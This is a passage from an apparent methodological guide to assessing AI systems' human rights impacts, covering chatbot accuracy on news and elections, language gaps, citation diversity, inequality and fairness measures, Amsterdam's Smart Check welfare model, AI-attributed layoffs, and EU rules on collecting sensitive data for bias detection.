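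The two methods work best together. The *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer* argues that automated monitoring has to mirror real conversations to be meaningful, so an assessor can use donated chats to write the script. Given Anthropic's findings, for example, a script about elections should include requests for help choosing between little-known judges as well as questions about deadlines.

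Neither method measures what people end up knowing. The assessor needs an experiment to measure that. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes one by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested how using AI for political information affected people's knowledge of key issues. Participants learned about as much from chatbots as from searching the web themselves. A chatbot with a noticeable error rate can therefore still leave people better informed on average, though this doesn't help a voter who missed a deadline because of an error.

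### Tests on news and voting

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, the German international broadcaster, they reviewed about 3,000 answers to common questions such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?"

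The EBU (2025) reported at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. Including minor problems raises the overall figure to 81%, according to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers.

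The BBC had run a smaller test in February 2025, in which 51% of answers had significant problems. ASIS International gives 37% for the later round, which presumably covers only the BBC's part, since the result for all the broadcasters was 45%. The drop from 51% to 37% suggests that the assistants improved, but both figures are now old. The broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

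The journalists' expertise is a strength of the study, but broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences and have an interest in how assistants treat their material. The journalists also didn't mark any ordinary search results or news summaries by the same rules, so a reader can't tell how much worse off someone is for asking an assistant.

The largest test of AI answers about voting came shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe it in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, which covers 151,872 answers from seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned the test from the consultancy Dewey Digital, which took its questions word for word from Google's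 search suggestions and included 63 close races.

In a sample from October, 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. But only 5.9% of all answers could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

Much of the disagreement between tests comes from what they count as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. De la Fuente and colleagues found fault with 29% of English answers, and more than half of those were accurate but incomplete. In a human rights assessment, the main figure should be the share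 of answers that could cause someone to lose a right. The assessor can publish the broader failure rate beside it.

The benefits agency could run the same kind of test on questions about held payments. Suppose a quarter of the 8,000 people it checks each year ask a chatbot what to do, and 5.9% of them get a misleading answer, the same rate as in the voting test. About 120 people a year could then miss a deadline or fail to send a document. Old pages on the agency's website are a likely source of outdated deadlines, and the agency can correct those pages even though it doesn't control the chatbots.

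A chatbot's accuracy depends on the task as well as the topic. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the *Washington Post* had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across every US county. The chatbots failed 48% of the time to say which congressional district the address was in, and ChatGPT gave Missouri a Senate race that did not exist. A chatbot that answers single questions well may still fail when someone asks it to find every race on a ballot.

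### Differences between languages

De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71% of English answers to ordinary voting questions as accurate and complete, but only 55% of Spanish ones. In their summary, they describe this gap of 16 percentage points as a decline of "16 percent", but the Spanish rate is about 23% lower than the English rate. Assessors should publish both rates to avoid this confusion.

Omissions accounted for about 64% of the gap. Spanish speakers often got the right basic answer without the deadline or exception they needed to act on it. The share of outdated or false answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. GPT-5.5 lost only seven points in Spanish, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%, so a large gap is avoidable.

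On the leading questions, by contrast, the models rejected false claims about as often in Spanish (89%) as in English (91%). An assessor who tested only resistance to misinformation would have missed the language gap.

Marking is a particular risk in this kind of comparison because the people who mark the Spanish answers may be stricter. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the English and Spanish answers side by side for 25 questions on which the marks differed most. An earlier test of five models on 25 election questions, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, also found a gap, with inaccurate information in 52% of Spanish answers and 43% of English ones.

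Refusals can hide a language gap if the assessor leaves them out of the error rate. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that 32% of Spanish voting questions led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If 10% of the answers given in each language were wrong, the error rates would be identical, but 77% of English questions would get a correct answer (0.86 × 0.9), compared with 61% of Spanish ones (0.68 × 0.9). The share of all questions that receive a correct and complete answer is therefore the better measure for comparing languages.

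Spanish speakers also have more trouble checking the answers they get, because only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish.

### Diversity and support of sources

A common measure of diversity is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The assessor works out each source's share of all citations, squares the shares and adds them up:

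concentration = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

The concentration of a chatbot's citations is the sum of the squares of each source's share. It is 1 if every citation goes to one source, and it approaches 0 as citations spread over many. Suppose a chatbot cites three newspapers, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The concentration is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Dividing 1 by this figure gives the effective number of sources, about 2.6. If the shares were 80%, 10% and 10%, the concentration would be 0.66 and the effective number only about 1.5, although the chatbot still cites three newspapers.

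Source diversity matters on contested questions, such as whether a candidate's housing policy would work, so the assessor should calculate the index separately for those. A voter who wants to know a registration deadline needs one correct official page. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, 95% of GPT-5.5's citations on ordinary voting questions went to government sources, which gives an effective number of about 1.1 source types. Gemini cited government sources 38% of the time, and these two models were the most accurate of the six.

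An AI system cites different types of sources depending on the question. When Dewey Digital asked about common attacks on candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, and local news rose to 31%.

The index can mislead in two ways. First, if half of a chatbot's users see only one newspaper and half see only another, the pooled figure is two sources, although each person has seen only one. The assessor should therefore also calculate the index for each answer or each donor. Second, the index counts sources separately even when they have the same owner. On the leading questions, Instagram and Facebook made up 99% of the social media citations from Muse Spark, and Meta owns all three.

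To measure source support, the assessor opens each link in an answer and checks whether the page contains the claim. An unsupported answer may be true, but the reader can't confirm it from its links. In a study commissioned by the *New York Times*, the linked pages did not support between 37% and 56% of the Google AI Overview answers examined, according to States United Democracy Center.

An answer can also match its source and still be false. In October 2026 the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been inventing survey results. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found the firm's polls in AI answers about 15 races. Major poll aggregators had included them too, so a careful reader would probably have believed them. The *Washington Post* traced many errors in its voter guides to websites that appeared to be partly AI-written. Assessors therefore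 have to mark whether the source supports an answer separately from whether the answer is accurate.

### Effects on the supply of information

All of these indicators test answers that depend on facts someone else gathered. If people read an AI summary instead of visiting the newspaper it draws on, the newspaper loses advertising and subscribers and may eventually stop covering the subject, even if the summary is accurate. An accuracy score would show this damage only later, if at all, because evaluators have no reference answer for a question about, for example, a council meeting that no reporter attended.

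In August 2025, 65% of US adults at least sometimes saw AI summaries in search results, according to the Pew Research Center. In Pew's earlier analysis of browsing records from March 2025, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. Part of this difference may arise because summaries appear more often for questions that a short answer can satisfy.

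Suppose a local newspaper receives 50,000 visits a month from search. If summaries start to appear on 40% of those searches and halve the clicks, the newspaper loses 10,000 visits a month, a fifth of its search traffic. Local outlets are especially important because AI systems rely on them. In the midterm test, local and regional news made up 17% of all citations, compared with 10.8% for national news.

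It is difficult to prove that AI caused a loss of access to information. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) notes that visits to trusted news sites have fallen as chatbot use has risen. However, local newspapers were losing readers long before chatbots existed. A better design follows individuals. Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht tracked the browsing of 2,041 people who took up chatbots in 2022 and 2023, and compared them with people who had not yet started. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, nothing changed for the first five months, so a three-month study would have found no effect. These people used early chatbots, and users of current ones may have different habits.

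A company that runs an AI search product can help assessors measure its effect on news outlets by publishing how many visits it sends to a news site for every 1,000 times it cites or summarises that site. Assessors also need outside figures, such as the number of reporters working in each region and the number of original local stories they publish each month. They should start collecting these figures before the product launches, continue for years afterwards, and compare the results with regions where it launches later. An AI system may keep citing a closed outlet's stories if they remain online, so assessors should also record the age of the cited pages.

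## Measuring inequality

The gap between an AI system's English and Spanish answers about voting is an inequality between groups. The best-known measures of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, compare individuals without regard to the groups they belong to. Human rights law is much stricter about inequality between groups, because it bans discrimination but sets no limit on how much richer one person may be than another.

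### Inequality between individuals

The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to nearly 1, when one person has all of it. To calculate it, the assessor takes every possible pair of people and adds up the differences between their incomes:

Gini = sum of the differences for all pairs ÷ (number of people × total income)

Suppose five people have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. The income differences between the ten possible pairs of people add up to 400 and the total income is 200, so the Gini coefficient is 400 ÷ (5 × 200) = 0.40. If the poorest person's income falls from 10 to 5, the differences add up to 420, the total income is 195, and the coefficient rises to 420 ÷ (5 × 195) = 0.43.

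The Palma ratio divides the income share of the richest 10% by that of the poorest 40%. If the richest tenth receive 30% of all income and the poorest 40% receive 20%, the ratio is 1.5. The Palma ratio is easier to explain than the Gini coefficient, but it leaves out the half of the population in between.

In the example, the loss hit one person in five, but an AI system may harm only a few thousand people in a country of millions. In that case the Gini coefficient barely changes, and neither does the poverty rate. Suppose 4,000 of the poorest people in a country of 10 million live on 30% of the average income and lose half of it for a year. A Gini coefficient of 0.3000 would rise to about 0.3001, a change many times smaller than the sampling error in a typical income survey. The Palma ratio would also barely change, because the poorest 40% of that country includes 4 million people, and only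 4,000 of them lost income.

Neither measure depends on who has which income. If the person with 10 and the person with 100 swapped incomes, the Gini coefficient would still be 0.40. A hiring model could therefore shift well-paid jobs from women to men without changing the coefficient for individual earnings.

These indices are more useful when the system affects the income of everyone in the population being measured. A delivery company whose algorithm assigns jobs to 3,000 couriers could calculate the Gini coefficient of their hourly earnings before and after it changes the algorithm.

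### Gaps and ratios between groups

A selection rate is the share of a group that a system picks out, such as for a job interview or an investigation. An error rate is the share of a group for whom the system produces the wrong result, and it needs a clearly stated denominator. The benefits agency's main error rate is its lead indicator, the share of eligible claimants whose payment it held.

In the earlier example, the agency held payments for 2% of eligible claimants. Suppose it uses its model more widely in the second year and holds payments for 6% of eligible minority claimants and 4% of the rest. The gap is 2 percentage points (6 − 4) and the ratio is 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). If 40,000 of the 200,000 eligible claimants belong to the minority, the agency holds payments for 2,400 of them and for 6,400 other people. At the 4% rate, it would hold payments for 1,600 minority claimants, 800 fewer.

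The assessor should publish the gap and the ratio together. If the rates were 0.06% and 0.04%, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the gap would represent only eight people. The ratio also depends on whether the assessor counts the harm or its absence. The agency paid 94% of eligible minority claimants and 96% of other eligible claimants without a hold, a ratio of 0.98, which looks almost equal. Under the "four-fifths rule" that US regulators use for hiring, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. An agency that applied this rule to uninterrupted payments would pass easily, so it should compare the rates of harm instead.

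Equal treatment can still lead to unequal outcomes, so outcomes need their own comparison. Suppose 6% of eligible minority claimants have a hold, compared with 4% of other eligible claimants, a ratio of 1.5. If a hold causes half of the affected minority claimants to go without food, but only a quarter of the other affected claimants, then 3% of all eligible minority claimants go without food because of a hold, compared with 1% of the rest, a ratio of 3.

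| Measure | Example | Rights it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient or Palma ratio | Hourly earnings among a platform's couriers | Work (fair pay); background for an adequate standard of living |
| Gap in selection rates | Share of applicants who get an interview, by sex and age | Equality and non-discrimination; work |
| Gap in error rates | Share of eligible claimants with a held payment, by group | Equality and non-discrimination; social security |
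| Gap in outcomes | Share of eligible claimants who go without food during a hold, by group | Equality and non-discrimination; adequate standard of living |

A gap can oblige the agency to justify itself, as the Czech schools case showed, even though it is not enough to prove discrimination. The agency might reply that minority claimants send in more incomplete forms. The assessor would then ask whether the forms are available in their language.

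### Why fairness measures can conflict

Suppose two groups each make 1,000 claims. In group A, 100 of the claims are wrong, and in group B, 50 are. A model catches 60% of the wrong claims in both groups and mistakenly holds 4% of the valid ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims held | 60 | 30 |
| Valid claims held | 36 | 38 |
| Selection rate (share of all claims held) | 9.6% | 6.8% |
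| False positive rate (share of valid claims held) | 4% | 4% |
| False discovery rate (share of held claims that are valid) | 37.5% | 55.9% |

An honest claimant is equally likely to have a claim held in either group. Members of group A can still object that the model selects them more often, and members of group B can object that most of the holds on their claims are unjustified. If the agency held more claims in group B to equalise the selection rates, it would almost certainly hold more valid claims there too.

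The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2016 that this conflict is unavoidable. If two groups differ in the share of their claims that are wrong, a model that makes mistakes can't have the same false positive rate, the same false discovery rate and the same share of missed wrong claims for both. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps between the groups at once.

A human rights impact assessment should usually put the false positive rate first, because it measures the risk to people who have done nothing wrong. The selection rate is a useful check because it does not depend on officials' verdicts about which claims are valid. If officials search one group's papers harder, they will find more mistakes there, and that group's false positive rate may then look lower than it really is.

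### Two Dutch welfare cases

The best-known example of unequal errors in a benefits system comes from the Netherlands, where the national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who received childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. Those parents came from fewer than one in 200 Dutch households, so national inequality figures could hardly have revealed the problem, but a yearly count of wrongful accusations by family background probably would have.

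Amsterdam tried to avoid repeating this with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank records or visit applicants' homes, which could delay payments. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

Journalists obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version:

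| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% | 1.53 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% | 1.29 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% | 1.70 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of flagged applicants | 33.3% | 39.6% | 0.84 |

On the last measure, the model appears to favour non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. This was a reasonable aim, but that measure's denominator includes people whose applications did need investigation. The third measure is more relevant to applicants who had done nothing wrong, and on that measure the difference was 70% rather than 29%.

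Before the pilot, the city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

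To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western applicants. It did the reverse for applications that had not needed investigation. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often. The city claimed in *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

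The live pilot in 2023 contradicted this. Across nearly 1,600 applications, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A low threshold explains the extra investigations but not why the bias reversed. Chance may account for part of the reversal because the pilot covered so few applications.

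The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. A test on past applications had suggested that the model was fair, and only live results showed the bias that an assessment needs to detect. The city then went back to caseworkers whose bias it had also measured. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Stopping a biased model returns applicants to the previous process, which may also be discriminatory.

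### Groups that averages hide

Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than other applicants to face an investigation, and Lighthouse Reports found that this gap widened after Amsterdam reweighted the data to correct for bias. The city later said that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of a related problem. Correcting the average for migrants does not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular district. The second-year figures for the invented benefits agency could hide exactly this. Suppose half of each group are women, and the agency holds payments at these rates:

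| Eligible claimants | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 9% | 3% | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.25% | 4.75% | 4% |
| All | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Minority women are nearly three times as likely as other women to have a payment held, but a comparison by sex alone would show no difference, and a comparison by minority status alone would show a ratio of 1.5.

No agency can check every combination of characteristics. Two sexes, four age bands, five languages, and yes-or-no answers on disability and parenthood already make 160 groups, many of them too small for reliable figures. The agency can start with the Council of Europe's HUDERIA guidance, under which the team considers vulnerability and any known history of discrimination along with protected characteristics. In Amsterdam, though, history alone would have been too narrow a guide. The childcare scandal had drawn attention to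 migrants, which may be why the city concentrated on nationality. The agency should also ask claimants' organisations whom they most often see in trouble, and choose the combinations before it looks at the results.

### Employment, hiring and pay

The right to work covers fair access to jobs, fair conditions and protection from unfair dismissal, but it does not guarantee anyone a particular job. A fall in employment is therefore not a violation in itself. The assessor needs to know who is losing access to work and whether the employer treated them fairly.

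National totals are too coarse to measure an AI system's effect on inequality. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Neither figure isolates the effect of AI.

Payroll records by age and occupation are more informative. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month through June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect and divided them into five equal groups. Total employment at the sampled firms had grown by about 6% since November 2022, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

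Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Most of the change came from companies hiring fewer young people, and base pay moved little, so an assessor who tracked only layoffs and wages would have missed it. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 customer service staff leave each year. If the company introduces a chatbot and stops replacing those who leave, it has 200 fewer jobs after a year without dismissing anyone or cutting pay. The company should also count hires and unfilled vacancies, by age, sex and occupation. The people affected include applicants who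 never appear in its personnel records.

Whether AI caused the shortfall is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blames a job market in which companies neither hire nor fire much. This doesn't fully explain the shortfall, because young people's employment grew in occupations less exposed to AI. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or control for exposure to interest rates. However, it partly predates ChatGPT, shrinks when they control for education, and is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, not as an estimate of AI's effect. Assessors can use the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which extends this work with newer data, as background for a single employer's figures.

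Losing a job may affect a different age group from not being hired. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman Sachs found workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest when AI displaced them. An employer that dismisses staff should track whom it hires, how long the dismissed workers take to find new jobs, and what those jobs pay.

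### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The most quoted labour statistics on AI come from companies' own announcements. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, *Fortune*, December 2026) reports Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which is where the payroll data show most of the change.

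Goldman also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake, because the construction figure is an estimate rather than a headcount and the work ends when the building is finished. The jobs also go to different people, so a new contract for an electrician does not help a graphic designer who has lost work.

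Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI are erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find work, found that employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. The November figure was 20,992, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). These swings more likely reflect the timing of a few large announcements than changes in AI's ability to do people's work, which can't have fallen by 97% over the summer and then recovered. Some of the announced cuts may also be years away. For example, Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

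The share of job cuts that employers attribute to AI can also mislead. It rose from under 5% in the first 11 months of 2025 to 21% in the same months of 2026. The number of these cuts rose much less, from 54,694 to 142,393 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The share grew faster because total announced cuts fell by 41%.

Companies have reasons to overstate AI's role in layoffs. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the research firm Oxford Economics had argued that blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to earlier over-hiring. In August, Carl-Benedikt Frey, an economist who studies automation, told The Irish Times (2026) that he had seen no compelling evidence that companies attributing layoffs to AI were automating much work.

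Employers may underreport AI's role in layoffs on official forms. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that give notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and none cited AI or automation, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The count of zero is weak evidence of how many jobs AI replaced, because the state had not made clear whether companies had to answer, what counted as automation, or whether AI had to be the only reason.

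Better rules could make these reports more consistent. From July 2027, California will require employers to give notice when AI causes mass layoffs, and the state will publish quarterly summaries. Employers will still decide which cause to report, so an assessor should check an employer's explanation against its records. If a company says that AI replaced 50 claims handlers, the assessor can check whether an AI system now handles those claims or a contractor does.

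## Getting the data

An assessor can check an employer's account of its layoffs only if the employer kept the relevant records and will share them. Every other indicator also depends on data the assessor can obtain. Some data are already in a database, and some have to come from the people affected. The law often restricts the data that show whether a system treats ethnic groups or disabled people worse.

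### Seven kinds of source

| Source | What it measures | Who holds it | Delay | Usual bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System logs** | Scores, model version, decisions, cases where staff overruled the model | Deployer or supplier | Hours to days | Cover what the system did, not what happened to the person afterwards |
| **Complaints** | Problems that people noticed and reported | Deployer, ombudsman, courts, human rights institution | Weeks to months | Leave out people who don't know they can complain, or are afraid to |
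| **Administrative records** | Payments, appeals, evictions, hospital admissions | Public agencies, courts, hospitals | Days to months | Leave out people who never applied or gave up |
| **Official statistics** | Income, work, housing and health of the whole population | National statistical office | Often a year or more | Often miss homeless people, people in institutions and undocumented migrants |
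| **Surveys** | Hardship, well-being, opinions, group membership | Assessor or survey firm | Weeks to months | People in the most trouble may be the least likely to answer |
| **Interviews** | How a harm happened, and harms nobody had listed | Assessor | Weeks | Reach people with contacts, time and confidence |
| **Expert judgement** | Likely harms, legal meaning, local history | Academics, charities, UN experts | Days to weeks | Experts know best the cases that reached them |

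In the hypothetical benefits case, the log should show each claim's score, the threshold for a check, the model version and whether an official overruled the model. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a rise in held payments followed a software update. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which is too short to compare one year with the next, so the agency should set a longer period in its contract with the supplier.

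Complaints become more useful once the agency matches them to the log by claim number. A clerk will probably file a complaint under "late payment" without knowing that a model selected the claim. After matching, the assessor can count how many complaints came from people whose claims the model selected.

People who stop claiming a benefit drop out of administrative records, but official statistics can help to estimate how many there are. Suppose a household survey suggests that 12,000 single parents in a region are eligible and 9,000 of them claim. If the share who claim falls from 75% to 70% after the agency introduces the model, 600 fewer parents are getting the benefit, which would look like lower demand in the agency's own records.

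Kernell and Veiberg suggest adding questions about rights to the user tests that companies already run. This is cheap, but the testers are usually volunteers who are comfortable with technology. Before launch, when nobody has experience of the system, Kernell and Veiberg recommend consulting "proxies" for the people affected, such as organisations that work on algorithmic accountability. These groups may predict harms that a claimant could not. But they cannot replace claimants after launch, because a welfare advice charity, for example, mostly meets people who went looking for advice.

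Kernell and Veiberg also want the assessment to include an overview of which company data the team used, which it did not use and which the company did not make available. This overview takes little work compared with most requirements, and without it a reader can't distinguish an assessment that found no harm from one whose team lacked the records to find it.

### The UN human rights office's six principles

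Collecting data about people can itself harm them. OHCHR's guidance on a human rights-based approach to data, published in 2018, has six principles, which Kernell and Veiberg apply to digital products:

- **Participation.** The people affected, or their representatives, take part in collecting the data. If a recruitment system may disadvantage women, the team involves women and women's rights groups directly.
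- **Disaggregation.** The team reports results for each group. Perhaps only a few of the people whom a bank's algorithm scores believe that it discriminated against them, but nearly all of those few belong to one ethnic minority.
- **Self-identification.** People describe their own identity and may decline to disclose it.
- **Transparency.** The team explains its methods, how it chose participants, and what the assessment cannot achieve or promise.
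- **Privacy.** The team keeps answers confidential and publishes nothing that identifies a participant, especially where people risk retaliation.
- **Accountability.** The data should help to hold governments and companies to account, and the researchers answer for the quality of the data.

These principles can conflict. If a table shows that a small town has four deaf claimants and that the agency held payments to all of them, their neighbours can work out who they are. The agency can combine data from several towns or years before publishing, but this may hide a local problem. It should therefore also let an independent researcher see the detailed table under a duty of confidentiality.

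Some people decline to answer self-identification questions, and the agency should report them as a separate group. If it put payments on hold for 9% of them and 4% of everyone else, leaving them out would hide that difference. An OHCHR (2018) working document makes self-identification the rule unless a departure is justified. Measuring discrimination may justify one, since an official who treats a woman as Roma can harm her whether or not she calls herself Roma.

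Some data may be too dangerous to collect. A 2019 report to the UN Human Rights Council examines why data on sexual orientation and gender identity are needed and the risks of gathering and storing them. Where same-sex relationships are a crime, a leaked survey file could lead to arrests. An assessor there would do better to interview people through an organisation they trust and keep no list of names.

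### What EU law allows

To measure whether the agency holds payments to members of an ethnic minority more often than payments to other claimants, the assessor needs to know which claimants belong to that minority. European law restricts such data for good historical reasons. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands used the population register, which recorded religion, to find Jews for deportation. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used applicants' nationality in its risk scoring, and the Dutch data protection authority fined it €2.75 million in 2021.

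The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, and data about a disability usually counts as health data. Sex, age, nationality and first language are not special categories, so the agency can compare groups defined by them under the ordinary rules.

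One exception is explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and a claimant who needs the money may fear that refusing will count against her. Another covers processing that is necessary for a substantial public interest and has a basis in law. The original AI Act provided such a basis for detecting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The benefits agency is a deployer, so it could not have relied on that provision.

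The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this by adding Article 4a to the AI Act. The article extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble calls bias detection and correction a substantial public interest and notes that a deployer's actions can also cause bias. One of its examples is a risk-scoring tool for public permits that keeps certain groups from public services. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), most duties for high-risk systems like the agency's start only on 2 December 2027, so the agency can start looking for bias well before then.

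The processing must be strictly necessary, a limit that the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep when they reviewed the proposal in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Union also attached six conditions, all of which the organisation must meet:

1. It cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
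2. It limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people see the data.
4. It does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or let them access it.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
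6. It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The fourth condition creates the most difficulty for an independent assessment, because the agency can't rely on Article 4a to give a university a file of claimants' ethnic origins. Even hiring a contractor is risky, because it is unclear whether "other parties" in Article 4a excludes contractors that process data on an organisation's behalf, as the GDPR's defined term "third party" does. The fifth condition complicates yearly monitoring, because the agency can keep the finished tables if they identify nobody but may have to collect the underlying data again.

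Article 4a permits deployers to look for bias but states expressly that it does not oblige them to. An agency can therefore choose not to find out whether it treats minorities worse, at least under this provision. This is a serious weakness, because the agency can then use claimants' privacy as an excuse not to examine its own conduct.

### Three ways to find out who belongs to a group

**Self-report** is the most accurate way to record identity, since people usually know their own identity. The agency could ask a voluntary question on a form separate from the claim, explain that investigators will never see the answer, and store it in a different database. An independent survey organisation would probably get more answers than the agency. The main source of error is people declining to answer, and those who have experienced discrimination have the most reason to decline.

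**Record linkage** uses information that people have already given to another body. A national statistical office may have each person's ethnic group from a census. The agency sends the office a list of claimants, marking those whose payments it held. The office matches the two files, removes the names and returns only a table of rates. The ethnic data never leave the office, which would use them under its own legal powers rather than under Article 4a. The agency still needs a legal basis for sending its list, and if the benefit is for disabled people, the list itself reveals health data.

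Linkage can cover every claimant at low cost, but it fails when records don't match. This is more likely for people who move often or whose names officials spell in several ways, and many of them belong to the minorities in question. The office should publish the share of claimants it failed to match and how often the agency held those claimants' payments. Linkage to the census would not work for ethnicity in France or Germany, because neither census asks about it.

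**Inference** means estimating a person's ethnicity from their name and address. US researchers often use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which starts with the ethnic make-up of everyone with a given surname, adjusts it for the make-up of the neighbourhood, and produces a probability for each group. The agency would not need to ask people their ethnicity, but it would still be subject to data protection law. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2022 that data that can reveal a sensitive characteristic by deduction can fall under the GDPR's special categories.

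Random errors in guessing which group each claimant belongs to make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the 200,000 eligible claimants, and the agency holds payments for 6% of the minority and 4% of the rest. A name-based tool correctly labels 70% of the minority and wrongly labels 3% of everyone else as minority.

| | True members | Others | Total | Payments held | Rate |
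|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled minority | 7,000 | 5,700 | 12,700 | 648 | 5.1% |
| Labelled as others | 3,000 | 184,300 | 187,300 | 7,552 | 4.0% |

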